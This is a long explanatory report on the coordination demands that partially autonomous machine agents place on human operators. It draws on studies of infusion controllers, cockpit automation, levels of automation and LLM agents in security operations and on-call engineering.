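# Designing a Partially Autonomous Machine Agent as a Team Member: The New Coordination Demands on Human Operators

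## What it means to add a machine agent to a team

Human-machine coordination is the work people do to keep their actions in step with those of a machine that can act by itself. It matters most in jobs where events move fast and mistakes have serious consequences, such as flying an airliner, giving anaesthesia, running a power station or restoring a failed computer service. The machines range from the flight computers of the 1980s to today's software agents, which run on language models. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have followed the subject for more than forty years. They have repeatedly found that such a machine creates new work for its operators, even when it does its own task well. Operators are the pilots, nurses, controllers and engineers who work alongside the machine and answer for the result.

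### A drip controller in the operating room

During heart surgery, an anaesthesiologist keeps the patient's blood pressure and heart rate within limits by dripping strong drugs into a vein. Without a machine, the doctor opens or closes a clamp on the tube, counts drops for a few seconds, looks at the monitor and adjusts again. This is fiddly, but the doctor always knows roughly how much drug is running because they have just set the flow by hand.

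Then the hospital buys automatic infusion controllers. The doctor enters a target in drops per minute, and the controller counts the drops as they form, compares the count with the target and adjusts the flow. If it cannot regulate the flow, it stops and sounds an alarm. Up to six of these may stand by the patient, each with a different drug, three multi-purpose buttons and a small screen. On paper the hospital has removed the job of counting drops. In practice the doctor now has to:

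- assemble and set up each controller correctly before the drug is urgent
- keep track of which controllers are running, and at what rate
- work out, after an alarm, whether any drug went in while the controller was in trouble
- judge whether a jump in blood pressure comes from the patient, the surgeon or a controller
- time any dose given by hand so that it does not pile up on a dose from the machine

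Coordination demands are the things an operator must do to keep their actions synchronised and consistent with the machine's. The coordination cost is the time, attention and effort these things take.

Richard Cook, David Woods and colleagues investigated a controller of this kind in the early 1990s, after several incidents in which it delivered a drug when it should have been off. The device showed so little of what it was doing that the doctors did not suspect it was causing the changes they saw in their patients. They treated those changes by other means, and no patient was harmed. The device's alarms sounded most often while patients were coming off the heart-lung machine, when doctors are busiest. Human-factors researchers call this clumsy automation, meaning automation that saves effort in quiet periods and adds work in busy ones.

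### Between a tool and full automation

The infusion controller is a partially autonomous machine agent, meaning it starts and carries out some actions without a direct command for each, while people still do part of the task and remain responsible for it.

A machine agent differs from a tool because it can act without a command for each step. A syringe does nothing until somebody presses it, so nothing can go wrong until somebody acts. Once a machine can carry out a long sequence by itself, the operator can also err by failing to step in. Airliners reached this point decades ago. Their computers can fly from shortly after take-off through landing, and they can switch modes without a command from the pilot at that moment, for instance on reaching a preset altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Pilots still have to follow what the computers are doing, even when they don't touch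 the controls for ten minutes.

A partially autonomous agent differs from full automation because people keep some responsibility for its operation. Passengers in a modern lift have no part in running it and aren't expected to watch its control logic. Many machines that vendors call autonomous still leave people with some responsibility, as accidents tend to show. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a fatal 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car failed to identify a person with a bicycle and brake. Five years later, the human safety driver, whom the law still treated as an operator, pleaded guilty to an endangerment charge.

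Whether a machine is a tool or an agent depends on its permissions as much as on its intelligence. A language model that suggests a command and waits for an engineer to run it is a tool under this definition. If the same model has permission to run commands, change settings and restart servers, it is a partially autonomous machine agent. Much office software is now changing from tool to agent. According to Fortune (2026), the newest AI agents call other tools, trigger actions and pass work from one system to another, so employees become responsible for directing and overseeing them. Fortune also reports that most companies do not train their staff for that job.

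### The comparison with a new team member

The central claim of this field is that creating partially autonomous machine agents is "in part, like adding a new team member", as Nadine Sarter wrote in a passage that O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the machines* quotes. Expanding the machine's role changes how the whole group cooperates and often changes the human role profoundly.

The comparison grew out of research by Woods, Sarter, Cook and colleagues in cockpits and operating rooms during the 1990s. Airlines had introduced highly computerised flight decks, which brought a new kind of incident. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) attributed these incidents to a breakdown in coordination between the crew and the automation, while people in the industry mostly argued over whether crew error or too much automation was to blame. Woods and Sarter had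 talked with pilots and instructors, collected surveys and incident reports, and watched crews fly full missions in simulators. Pilots kept asking the same questions about the flight computers: "What is it doing now?" "Why did it do this?" "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

People would ask much the same questions about a new colleague whom nobody had briefed. When designers heard about the incidents, they often replied that the system had performed as designed, which could be true. A flight computer can follow its logic exactly and a competent pilot can act sensibly on what the displays show, yet the aircraft can still fly through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Inspecting either the pilot or the computer alone will not reveal the fault, so Woods and Sarter argued for treating the people and the automation as a single team.

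There is strong evidence that these demands exist, since the researchers saw the breakdowns directly in simulators and found similar patterns in medicine. The evidence on how much harm follows is weaker. Woods and Sarter reported that the breakdowns happened only occasionally in everyday flying and mostly had no serious consequences, because skilled crews caught them. A small number contributed to accidents.

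A newcomer also changes how the existing team members deal with each other, an effect that a study of one user and one screen would miss. When two pilots work with conventional controls, each can see much of what the other is doing and intends to do. When one of them types instructions into a flight computer, the other sees only someone typing. Sarter and Woods found that working through shared keyboards and displays tends to hide these cues, which makes it harder for the crew to maintain a shared understanding of the flight. Some of the extra coordination work a machine creates can therefore fall on conversations between people, where it is easily overlooked.

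The SafeTeam project's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) starts from the fact that operators must be able to coordinate with new AI tools, and advises designers to consider this as early as possible in the design cycle.

### The substitution myth

The main obstacle to taking that advice is what researchers call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can replace a person at one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Hardly anyone would defend this belief explicitly, but project teams rely on it when they list the tasks in a job, ask whether a person or a machine does each one better, and allocate them accordingly. Tables of these relative strengths are often called Fitts lists, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, and O'Reilly notes that they still heavily influence airline automation.

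The method assumes that tasks are separable, like bricks in a wall. The infusion controller shows two ways in which this fails.

When a task moves to a machine, people still have work to do. Somebody has to instruct the machine, check that it is working and step in when it isn't. Olson, reviewing research on the drawbacks of cockpit automation, describes pilots as working with automated systems rather than being replaced by them. Instructing, monitoring and intervening each create a new opportunity for error.

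The other, which is easier to overlook, is that the old task may have served a second purpose that nobody wrote down. Counting drops was a chore, but it was also how the anaesthesiologist knew what was going into the patient. A comparison of who counts drops better would not have revealed this. When the controller took over the counting, the anaesthesiologist lost that source of knowledge, and the hospital had to supply the knowledge in some other way or do without it.

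People then adapt by developing new routines, dropping old skills and working around whatever is awkward in the machine, so the job after a year may differ from both the old job and the planned one. This is why critics of Fitts lists think better lists will not help. The lists divide tasks between people and machines, but it is harder to work out how the two will work together.

*Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (Woods, 2015) compares common promises about autonomous machines with what operators experience. Developers promise that the machine will take work away, focus users' attention on the right answer, and require less training, and that the old displays will suffice. Operators instead find new kinds of mental work, often at the wrong times. They have more threads to track, need new knowledge and more practice, and find that the old displays do not support their new roles.

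Even so, more precise control of a dangerous drug may be well worth five extra demands on the doctor. For some machines, the substitution assumption is also nearly true. People readily hand a task to a simple mechanism that always does the same thing and whose workings they can see, such as a thermostat, and they rarely have to think about it again. The assumption becomes less accurate as the machine does more by itself, works in more varied conditions, and shows less of what it is doing.

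### What people need in order to work together

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) examines what good coordination requires. It extends the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of how two people manage a conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. These are all examples of joint activity, work where each party's actions depend on what the others do. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are not engaged in joint activity, because neither one's playing depends on the other's. Interdependence means the ways in which one party's action needs, limits or can improve another's.

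On this account, joint activity requires that the parties agree to work together, can predict and redirect each other, and share enough common ground.

The agreement, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, usually goes unspoken. They explain it with a convoy of two cars, an example they adapt from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he will follow Alice. If Alice has agreed to this, she slows down, stays out of gaps that only one car can get through, and ignores a complicated short cut. She also owes Bob a signal before she abandons the arrangement. If a friend set up the convoy and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed, he may conclude that she is lost when she turns into a series of side streets, and drive off while she circles back to look for him. The compact, which the parties have to keep renewing, commits each of them to giving up some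 convenience, repairing misunderstandings, and giving notice before they drop out.

Predictability is how well one party can foresee what another will do next, how long it will take, and how hard it will be for them. Shared procedures help partly by making silence informative. If a colleague always calls out on seeing a certain symptom and has stayed silent, the symptom probably hasn't appeared.

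Directability is how readily one party can change what another is doing. It matters because conditions and priorities change during the work, and a plan that nobody can adjust soon stops fitting them. For a machine, the useful definition is narrower and requires that the operator can change what the machine is doing without taking over the whole task.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, and Klein and colleagues treat it as perhaps the most important basis for predicting one another. It includes what people knew before they started, what has happened since, and where things stand now. It also lets people coordinate with few words. A relay runner coming up behind a team-mate calls out a single word, and the team-mate reaches back for the baton. In one operation they describe, a senior anaesthesiologist came back into the room, glanced at the monitors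 and remarked on the patient's fast heartbeat. The resident replied only that fast was better than slow. From this reply, which would have meant nothing to an outsider, the senior doctor learned that his reading of the situation was incomplete, and the two could start working out why the heart had slowed down earlier.

Common ground also decays, and then someone has to work to repair it. During one Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a particular staff officer had noticed it, so he telephoned to make sure. He was doing an aide's job because the technology distributed the information without showing who had taken it in.

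### Where machines fall short

Machines meet these requirements less well than people do, as an example from Woods and Sarter shows. Ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, so one side produces less lift than the other. The autopilot corrects for this, and corrects more as the ice thickens. The aircraft keeps flying normally, and nothing alerts the crew to how much the autopilot is correcting. Eventually the autopilot nears its limit, and the crew takes over late and unprepared, with an aircraft that is suddenly hard to handle. Passing a task, or part of one, between machine and operator is called a transfer of control, and this is an example of a "bumpy" transfer.

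A human co-pilot in the autopilot's place would probably have mentioned at some point that the aircraft was getting harder to hold. Even if the co-pilot had said nothing, the effort would have been visible, and the captain could have asked what was wrong.

With the autopilot, none of the four requirements is fully met. It drops out of the joint work without the advance notice required by the compact. The crew's common ground is wrong because they believe the aircraft is working normally, and they cannot predict the handover. They can redirect the autopilot, at least by switching it off, but have no reason to do so until late.

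An alarm with a fixed threshold is of limited help because it tends to go off too early, so that crews learn to resent it, or too late to be useful. The crew needs to know when the autopilot is having trouble but has not yet failed. Whether a given correction counts as trouble depends on the weather, the phase of flight and what else is going on, and a competent colleague makes that judgement without being asked.

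Woods traces the point that machines are literal-minded to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote about it in 1950. A machine acts on its model of the world and cannot tell whether that model matches the world it is in. People are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. When the model does not match, a person has to notice and correct the mismatch. Two colleagues can share the work of coordinating, but an operator working with a machine therefore has to do most of the machine's share too, unless the designers have built some of that work into the machine.

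Language models may have changed some of this. In 2004, researchers could write that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the sort of compact that people form. Current agents can report progress, accept corrections and ask what the operator meant, all in ordinary sentences. That should make them easier to direct than a flight computer with a keyboard and a tree of menus. But they may well be harder to predict, because the more freely an agent adapts its approach to circumstances, the harder it is for anyone to know beforehand what it will do. Greater capability does not automatically make a machine a better partner. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue in *No AI Is an Island* that intelligent systems need teaming competence by design, and that this need should shape which AI capabilities developers build and how.

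### Is "teammate" the wrong word?

Some researchers think that comparing machines to human teammates does harm. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people rely on in a teammate, so human teams would come to distrust and reject them. They preferred to look for ways robots and people could complement each other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also objects to the word "teammate". He thinks it leads designers to imitate people when they should be building powerful tools that people control, and that it obscures the fact that responsibility stays with humans.

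A human team member can apologise, lose a licence or go to court, and a machine can do none of these. In the Uber case, only the human operator could plead guilty. Calling a machine a team member may also raise hopes that the results do not support. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team* describes a study from MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence which found that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, and the average does not isolate coordination as the cause. Still, the finding is relevant to a buyer who expects a new team member to make the team stronger.

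Woods and Sarter quote a mocking definition of an "agent" as a program with an interface so obscure that the user has to think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person". A flight computer can give the same impression even though it follows fixed rules. Its behaviour would look entirely mechanical to a pilot who could see every input and remember every past instruction, but to a pilot who misses one of those facts, the aircraft seems to have a will of its own. The feeling of having company in the cockpit can thus be a symptom of poor displays, and a designer who tried to strengthen that feeling would make things worse.

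But the objection is to the name, and the coordination demands do not depend on it. The anaesthesiologist has to know whether the infusion controller is running, even if it is called a tool or an appliance rather than a colleague. The demands arise because the machine acts without a command for each action and its actions affect what the operator should do next. Shneiderman's preferred design, a powerful machine under firm human control, also requires people to be able to see what the machine is doing and change it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) ask for almost the same thing in *How to make automated systems team players*. Although their title uses the language of teams, the two properties they want in the machine from the beginning do not require it to resemble a person. These are directability and observability, which is how easily an operator can tell from the available data what the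 machine is doing and why.

The remaining disagreement is over how designers will use the metaphor. It is useful for raising questions, such as what a human in the machine's position would tell the others, when, and how they would interrupt. But designers who treat it as a description of the machine may assume abilities that the autopilot on the icy aircraft did not have. Sarter's "in part" is compatible with the first use but much less so with the second. A specification can avoid the dispute by stating the demand itself, for example that the anaesthesiologist must be able to tell at a glance which drugs are flowing.

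## Forecasting how the operator's job will change

To specify what an anaesthesiologist must see at a glance, a design team has to know what the anaesthesiologist does during an operation and how the machine will change that. The team must therefore start by studying how people work now, including during the busiest and most unusual periods, and forecasting what the agent will add to that work. This has to happen early because the findings may change which part of the job the team decides to automate.

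### Watching the work

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough version of this. Two doctoral students became analysts in a large university's security operations centre, which monitors the university's networks for intruders. Over about fourteen months, they worked regular shifts and kept notes on delays, switching between tools, moments of uncertainty and their colleagues' offhand remarks.

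They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab, pasting them into another and waiting. Deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion took only a small fraction of the time. So they built an agent that gathers the evidence and drafts the report, and left the decision to the analyst. They also noticed that experienced analysts investigating the same type of alert took the steps in different orders. Some looked up every outside address first, and others started with the machine inside the network. A written procedure would probably have shown only one of these orders.

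Few teams can put two people on shift for a year, so most have to choose carefully which hours to watch. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) point out in *Behind Human Error* that work in these fields alternates between quiet periods, when people set their own pace, and busy ones, when they have to keep up with events. They argue that a machine's effect on average workload matters less than its effect on each of these periods and on the operator's ability to move work between them. The observers therefore need to find the busiest periods, such as an approach to a crowded airport. If none occurs while they are there, they can interview the people who worked through the last one, as the investigators of the infusion controller did.

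The team then lists the work that the machine will create. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, uses a scheme from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a person supervising a machine plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. For a forecast it helps to divide the work slightly differently:

- instructing, which means deciding what the machine should do and telling it in a form it accepts
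- monitoring, or checking that it is doing so
- interpreting what it does, especially when that is unexpected
- correcting it, by changing its instructions or stopping it
- resynchronising, which means bringing the operator's own actions and plans back into line with the machine's after either has changed course

Olson's review describes how such tasks go wrong in a cockpit. Before the aircraft leaves its stand, pilots may enter navigation data that takes effect only many hours later, so a typing error can go unnoticed for most of the flight. People are also poor at watching for rare events. In surveys, most pilots said an automated system had surprised them.

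### Putting the new tasks on a timeline

A list like this does not show when the tasks will come up, so the team takes a real episode from before the machine existed and marks where each new task would have occurred.

For the infusion controllers, the episode could be a heart operation in which the doctor set every drip by hand. The doctor would set up the controllers before the drugs are urgent, when there is some time, although a mistake made then may only show up later. When the patient comes off the heart-lung machine, the doctor is adjusting several strong drugs, so giving the controllers new instructions, monitoring them and interpreting them all bunch together. Interpreting is hard because the controller could display several different messages for the same fault. Correcting means troubleshooting a controller while the patient's blood pressure is changing. The doctor has to resynchronise,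 by working out how much drug has gone in, before giving any further dose by hand. The controllers also regulated flow erratically while staff were moving the patient, so the doctor would need to watch them closely again at that point.

Almost everything after set-up happens in the same few minutes. A hospital could have drawn this timeline before buying the device if someone had tested the controller in those conditions.

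### Eight promises to check

Teams tend to miss such effects because the proposal for a new machine usually describes the opposite ones. In his 1996 chapter *Decomposing Automation*, Woods observed that people justify and market computer-based devices as reducing workload, citing the same features that research has shown to complicate the work. Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings compared promises with experience line by line in 1997. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, gives an eight-line version that works well as a checklist. For each promise in its proposal, the team looks for the effect in the middle column and writes down where on the timeline it would appear.

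| Promise | What tends to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes over a person's task and the results improve | The work changes, and people's roles and habits change with it | Banstola and colleagues saw security analysts start writing and maintaining the agent's standing instructions |
| It takes work off people | New mental work appears, often at bad times, and demands for more output use up the gain | Airlines used automation to do without the navigator and flight engineer, as Olson notes, leaving two pilots to supervise it |
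| It directs attention to the right answer | People have more threads to follow | Pilots must track which mode is flying the aircraft and which modes are waiting to engage |
| People need to know less | They need new knowledge and skills | Pilots who learned to program a holding pattern in training may be unable to recall how in flight |
| It works by itself | Cooperation with people becomes critical | At Nagoya in 1994 an autopilot tried to climb while the pilots tried to land, and 264 people died |
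| The existing displays will do | People need new kinds of feedback | After analysts commented on the security agent, its builders added screenshots of the pages it had consulted |
| It makes the system more flexible | Options and modes multiply, and so do the ways to go wrong | Woods counts at least five ways to change altitude through an airliner's computers |
| It reduces human error | New errors come from poor coordination | Near Strasbourg in 1992 a crew entered a descent angle, and the autopilot, in another mode, read it as a much steeper rate of descent |

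Under what Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, when an improvement creates some slack, the organisation uses it to raise the pace of work, so the operator ends up no less busy. Woods and Sarter saw the same thing in airline training. When instructors found a better way to teach, competitive pressure pushed airlines to use it to shorten courses, even though new cockpits gave pilots more to learn. Anyone forecasting that operators will have spare time for monitoring should therefore say who will protect that time.

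An alarm clock illustrates the last line. Someone setting an analog clock may be off by a few minutes. A digital clock removes that error but makes it possible to set the alarm twelve hours wrong. Counting only the errors it removes would make the digital clock look like a pure improvement.

The middle column generalises from research in cockpits, hospitals and similar places. It lists what to look for without estimating how likely it is, and some of the promises do come true. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians reported a lower mental workload with an AI assistant than without it, and the drop was largest among junior staff. Senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticising the assistant. One chief physician went through its cluttered charts at length to compare its logic with her own. A single forecast for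 all clinicians would have missed this difference, so the checklist is worth filling in separately for each kind of operator.

### Why the burden arrives at the worst moment

The escalation principle described by Woods and his colleagues explains the phrase "often at the wrong times" in that table. The more trouble there is in the process, or the faster events move, the more people have to monitor, find out and tell each other. If they do this through a machine, or also have to keep the machine informed, they have to interact with it more at those times.

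If an awkward menu takes an operator ten seconds per use, they hardly notice it in a quiet hour when they use it twice. During a bad five minutes they may need it ten times, which takes up a third of their time. Woods and colleagues add that computerisation ties the parts of a system more closely together, so a single fault may cause symptoms in places that seem unrelated. The operator then has more to diagnose and less time to do it.

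This is how a machine that looks helpful on average becomes clumsy automation, a term that Woods and colleagues trace to the psychologist Earl Wiener. Wiener's (1989) *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* reported on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about flying such an advanced aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload. Those mixed feelings would make sense if the automation helped them in some phases of a flight and hindered them in others.

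Later simulator research by Sarter and Woods also found that pilots lost track of what the flight computer was doing and missed mode changes that it made by itself. Programming the computer takes many keystrokes, sometimes across several display pages, and the pilot has to remember where each item is and how to enter it. This is tolerable in cruise, but near a busy airport, air traffic controllers change their instructions more often, and each change may mean more programming. When the pace rose, pilots tended to "escape" from the computer, as they called it, by giving up on the sophisticated modes and flying more directly. They therefore got the least from their most capable equipment when they were busiest.

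The escalation principle predicts the direction of the change but not its size, and it applies more to some tasks than to others. Operators can often do set-up in advance if the design lets them, but they cannot interpret an alarm before it sounds. An agent's benefits in a crisis may also outweigh the attention it takes, for instance if it collects evidence far faster than a person could. For each task on the timeline, the team has to ask whether the operator could do it earlier and, if not, what other work the operator would have to neglect at that point.

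### A new monitor in the heart-surgery room

Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, observed these changes when a new computer system for monitoring patients was introduced in cardiac anaesthesia. The doctors had previously used separate devices, each of which displayed and controlled one set of sensors. The new system combined these on a single screen with windows, menus and many ways to arrange the data. Cook and Woods followed the doctors' use of it through 22 heart or chest operations, most of which used a heart-lung machine. They used process tracing, which means reconstructing step by step what a person saw and did.

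The new screen added work to giving an anaesthetic. Doctors often had to call up closely related readings one after another, whereas the separate devices had shown them side by side. The windows they opened piled up and could cover a reading they needed to watch, so somebody had to tidy the screen from time to time.

One of the doctors' two responses was to change the device to suit their work, which Cook and Woods call system tailoring. They set up a fixed layout with each reading always in the same place, in effect rebuilding something like the old row of devices on the new screen. They did this before the busy part of the operation so they could touch the computer as little as possible later. According to *Behind Human Error*, which describes the same research, the doctors gave up many of the system's supposed advantages by doing so. A record of their menu use over the first three months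 shows that they used only a limited set of the available options.

They also changed their own work to suit the device, which is called task tailoring. They learned to tidy the screen during quiet periods and kept to a few familiar routes through the menus to avoid getting lost.

These adaptations helped only up to a point. A doctor who had not tidied the screen before the patient got into trouble might first have to rearrange windows to see what was wrong. Cook and Woods found that the new mental and physical burdens tended to fall at times of high demand, as is typical of clumsy automation. Woods and colleagues call such adaptations brittle to varying degrees, because they work in the conditions people devised them for but can fail when several complications coincide.

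Cook and Woods studied one system soon after it arrived, so the users' inexperience may explain some of the difficulty. Woods and colleagues are wary of that explanation, though. A device can seem to improve with time because its users are learning to avoid its bad parts.

### Workarounds hide the problem from designers

People find ways around clumsy machines in many settings. They do the awkward parts in advance, abandon complicated modes when busy, or trick the machine into silencing a nuisance alarm, because they are responsible for the result whether or not the equipment suits the job. Woods and colleagues point out that the harder operators work to make a machine fit, the smoother it looks from outside, and the less reason its designers have to change it.

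In one example from British Airways, training captains had devised their own lessons to stop pilots falling into a particular trap in the Airbus A320, yet the pilots were reluctant to admit that the design might have a shortcoming. Similarly, Cook, Woods and a colleague examined every incident in one medical service over six months. When a clumsy computer had played a part, the hospital's reviewers rarely discussed how people had to interact with it, concentrating instead on the individuals involved and their need to work around the machine better.

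A forecasting team should therefore collect the workarounds in the present job before adding a machine to it. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, an earlier account of the operating-room research, suggests that studying how users tailor their tools may expose previously hidden patterns in how they handle data and make decisions. For example, a fixed screen layout that everybody uses is good evidence that people need to find certain readings without searching. If a new agent moves those readings, operators will probably have to recreate the workaround.

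### New tasks for engineers on call

The new tasks are just as visible with today's agents. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, gave a language-model agent to a software team that runs an online data reporting service. Eight engineers took turns on call. The study covered 17 weeks and 232 tickets (customer requests for help or automatic alarms). The agent read each ticket, searched the team's runbook (instructions for diagnosing and fixing known problems) and could look through system logs. It typically posted its first assessment within about 36 seconds. In the second half of the study, another part of the system compared that assessment with what had fixed the problem and suggested changes to the runbook.

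The engineers still made the decisions, but they now had to read the agent's assessments, respond promptly to its requests for runbook updates, and review its proposed edits. They needed some training for this. Updating the runbook after an incident had already been part of the job, but nobody enforced it, and it ranked well below fixing live problems.

Engineers may have put off documentation when tickets piled up. The team made six runbook updates in the quietest of the first eight weeks, when it had three tickets, but only five in the two busiest, when it had 32. However, eight weeks is a very small sample, other development work can also produce updates, and D'Antonio and Xie saw no clear sign that the number of tickets drove the number of updates.

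It is also hard to tell how much time the agent saved. The average time to resolve an alarm fell during the first phase, from almost thirteen days in the third week to less than one in the eighth. In the second phase it fluctuated, rising from roughly one day in one week to almost nine in the next, which was the busiest week of the study. D'Antonio and Xie caution that many outside factors affect this measure and wish they had recorded the time to diagnosis instead. The engineers praised the system and wanted to keep it. The main gap for a forecaster is that the published measures cover tickets and documents but not the time engineers spent reading and reviewing.

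The security centre provides somewhat better evidence of a net gain. For the final four months, Banstola and colleagues let experienced analysts use their agent on real alerts if they wished. In more than 90% of cases, the analysts reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket. However, the comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took, and people who find a tool useful are the most likely to use it heavily.

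These analysts also took on new tasks. They checked the agent's evidence, supplied context it lacked, and wrote standing instructions for it, switching between several named versions. Checking was bearable because the agent laid out its evidence as an analyst would have by hand, in a format the students knew from their own shifts. Limiting the agent to reading data also helped, because its errors wasted an investigation but left no changes for an analyst to undo. Both choices reduced future coordination work, and both came from thinking about the analyst's job before settling the design.

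Most of the analysts were students who stayed for a year or two, and the centre was partly there to teach them. If they learned to judge evidence by gathering it by hand, the next group may be less able to check the agent. A forecast should at least raise this possibility, even though the effect would take longer to appear.

### How a forecast goes wrong

A forecast of the operator's job should include the tasks that the machine adds as well as those it removes. In British breast screening, two people normally read each scan. Replacing the second reader with an AI system would save one reading per case, but somebody would have to arbitrate when the AI and the remaining reader disagree. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* uses earlier figures of 132 seconds for an arbitration reading and 25 for an ordinary one, so each additional arbitration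 cancels the time saved on about five ordinary readings. Two human readers also disagree, so the forecast should count only the arbitrations that the AI would add.

More careful methods can have a similar flaw. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* combines two studies of how radiologists spend their time with published evidence on 15 AI applications to calculate how the hours for each task will change. Because the task list describes the present job, the calculation can include work created by the AI only as extra time on an existing task. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) describes a cruder version of this error among military buyers, the belief that automation reduces the need for staff and training.

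The new work a machine agent creates does not always outweigh the work it removes. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* reviewed 38 studies, of which 31 reported on efficiency. Of these, 22 found improvements and two found losses. Only five of the 38 examined workload or the number of steps in the work, and four of those found reductions. These results favour the machines, but five studies are little evidence for forecasting how an operator's workload will change.

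The other mistake is to watch only routine days. Most alerts in a security centre are harmless, so an average saving per ticket mainly reflects harmless tickets. It is a poor guide to a real intrusion, when several analysts may need the agent at once and its account of events might be wrong. Woods and colleagues argue that designers often build new technology around routine textbook cases, in which working with a clumsy machine causes the least difficulty.

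They recommend testing with complications that go beyond the standard method for handling a problem. A forecasting team can do this on paper, long before the machine exists. The team takes the timeline of an ordinary episode and adds a vague instruction, then a mistyped entry, then a second fault that starts before anyone has dealt with the first. After each addition, the team checks which of the new tasks fall in the same minute and who would be free to do them.

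## Mapping where human and machine actions depend on each other

The forecast timeline shows which of the operator's new tasks fall in the same minute. To move or remove one of them, the design team also has to know which of the operator's actions depend on the machine's, and vice versa. For example, an anaesthesiologist who needs to know what a controller has already delivered before choosing a dose has to wait for that information, even if the controller is working perfectly.

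Designers have two main ways to divide work between a person and a machine. The older one is to choose a level of automation, which sets how much of the task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. The other is interdependence analysis, in which designers go through the task piece by piece and ask how each party's actions affect the other's.

### The case for levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978. In the version that textbooks usually reproduce, it has ten levels, and the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 8 it reports only if asked, at level 9 only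 if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

Many later scales split the task into stages, because a machine may gather information almost unaided and still leave the decision to someone else. In a recent example, *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) names the eight levels of a NASA scale and applies them to a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Under "task delegation", the operator picks from tasks the system proposes, but the system goes ahead with its own choice if the operator takes too long. Under "goal delegation", the system creates and starts tasks by itself, and the operator can only step in afterwards. Two naval experts tried an interface for each of these two levels and did not clearly prefer either. The designers then mixed the levels, so that the system sorts incoming information largely by itself but waits for approval before any escalation.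 Two more experts tried the mixture, and they too wanted different levels at different stages. The trials involved only four people, and the designers list confusion about who is in control as a risk of mixing levels.

Critics have called such scales unscientific and said that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who have done much of the research on levels, replied in 2018, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises their arguments. They argue that a scale defines vague words like "semi-autonomous" and lets researchers systematically vary the machine's share of a task and measure the effect on the operator. The level can also change during the work, so choosing one does not fix the division of labour. And any design team has to decide how much control to give the machine, whether or not it uses a scale. Endsley chaired the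 National Academies committee, so the report's account is sympathetic to these arguments, but the last one is hard to dispute.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared levels of automation on a simulated control task. While the automation worked, people performed best when the machine carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Reviewers have since named a similar pattern the lumberjack effect, in which giving the machine more to do improves performance in normal operation but worsens it when the automation fails. Endsley and Kaber also found that having the person and the machine generate options together gave worse results than leaving that step to either one, so more collaboration is not always better.

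### What a level leaves out

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results carry over to trained people in complicated jobs. Only four of the 18 studies in the main review behind the lumberjack effect included anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, and listed 15 correlations between the level of automation and the operators' performance, workload or awareness. Twelve are listed as zero, meaning that the study found no statistically significant trend. Small studies often miss trends that exist, so levels may still matter for professionals, but these data are a poor basis for designing a cockpit or a control room.

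Practitioners have had trouble with levels of automation too. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report on several airlines that began with strict definitions of levels for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, and the combinations do not fit on a single scale from less to more automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

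A more basic problem is that a single level can cover machines that place very different demands on the operator. Imagine two infusion controllers that both act alone and report if asked, but one shows the flow over the past ten minutes and the other shows only the current setting. After an alarm, a doctor using the first can read off how much drug went in, while one using the second has to work it out. Moving a machine down a level can also make things worse if the doctor then has to approve each change while busy with other tasks.

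In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) pointed out that many supposedly different approaches to human-robot cooperation all relied on levels to decide who does which task. They wanted designers to start from interdependence instead.

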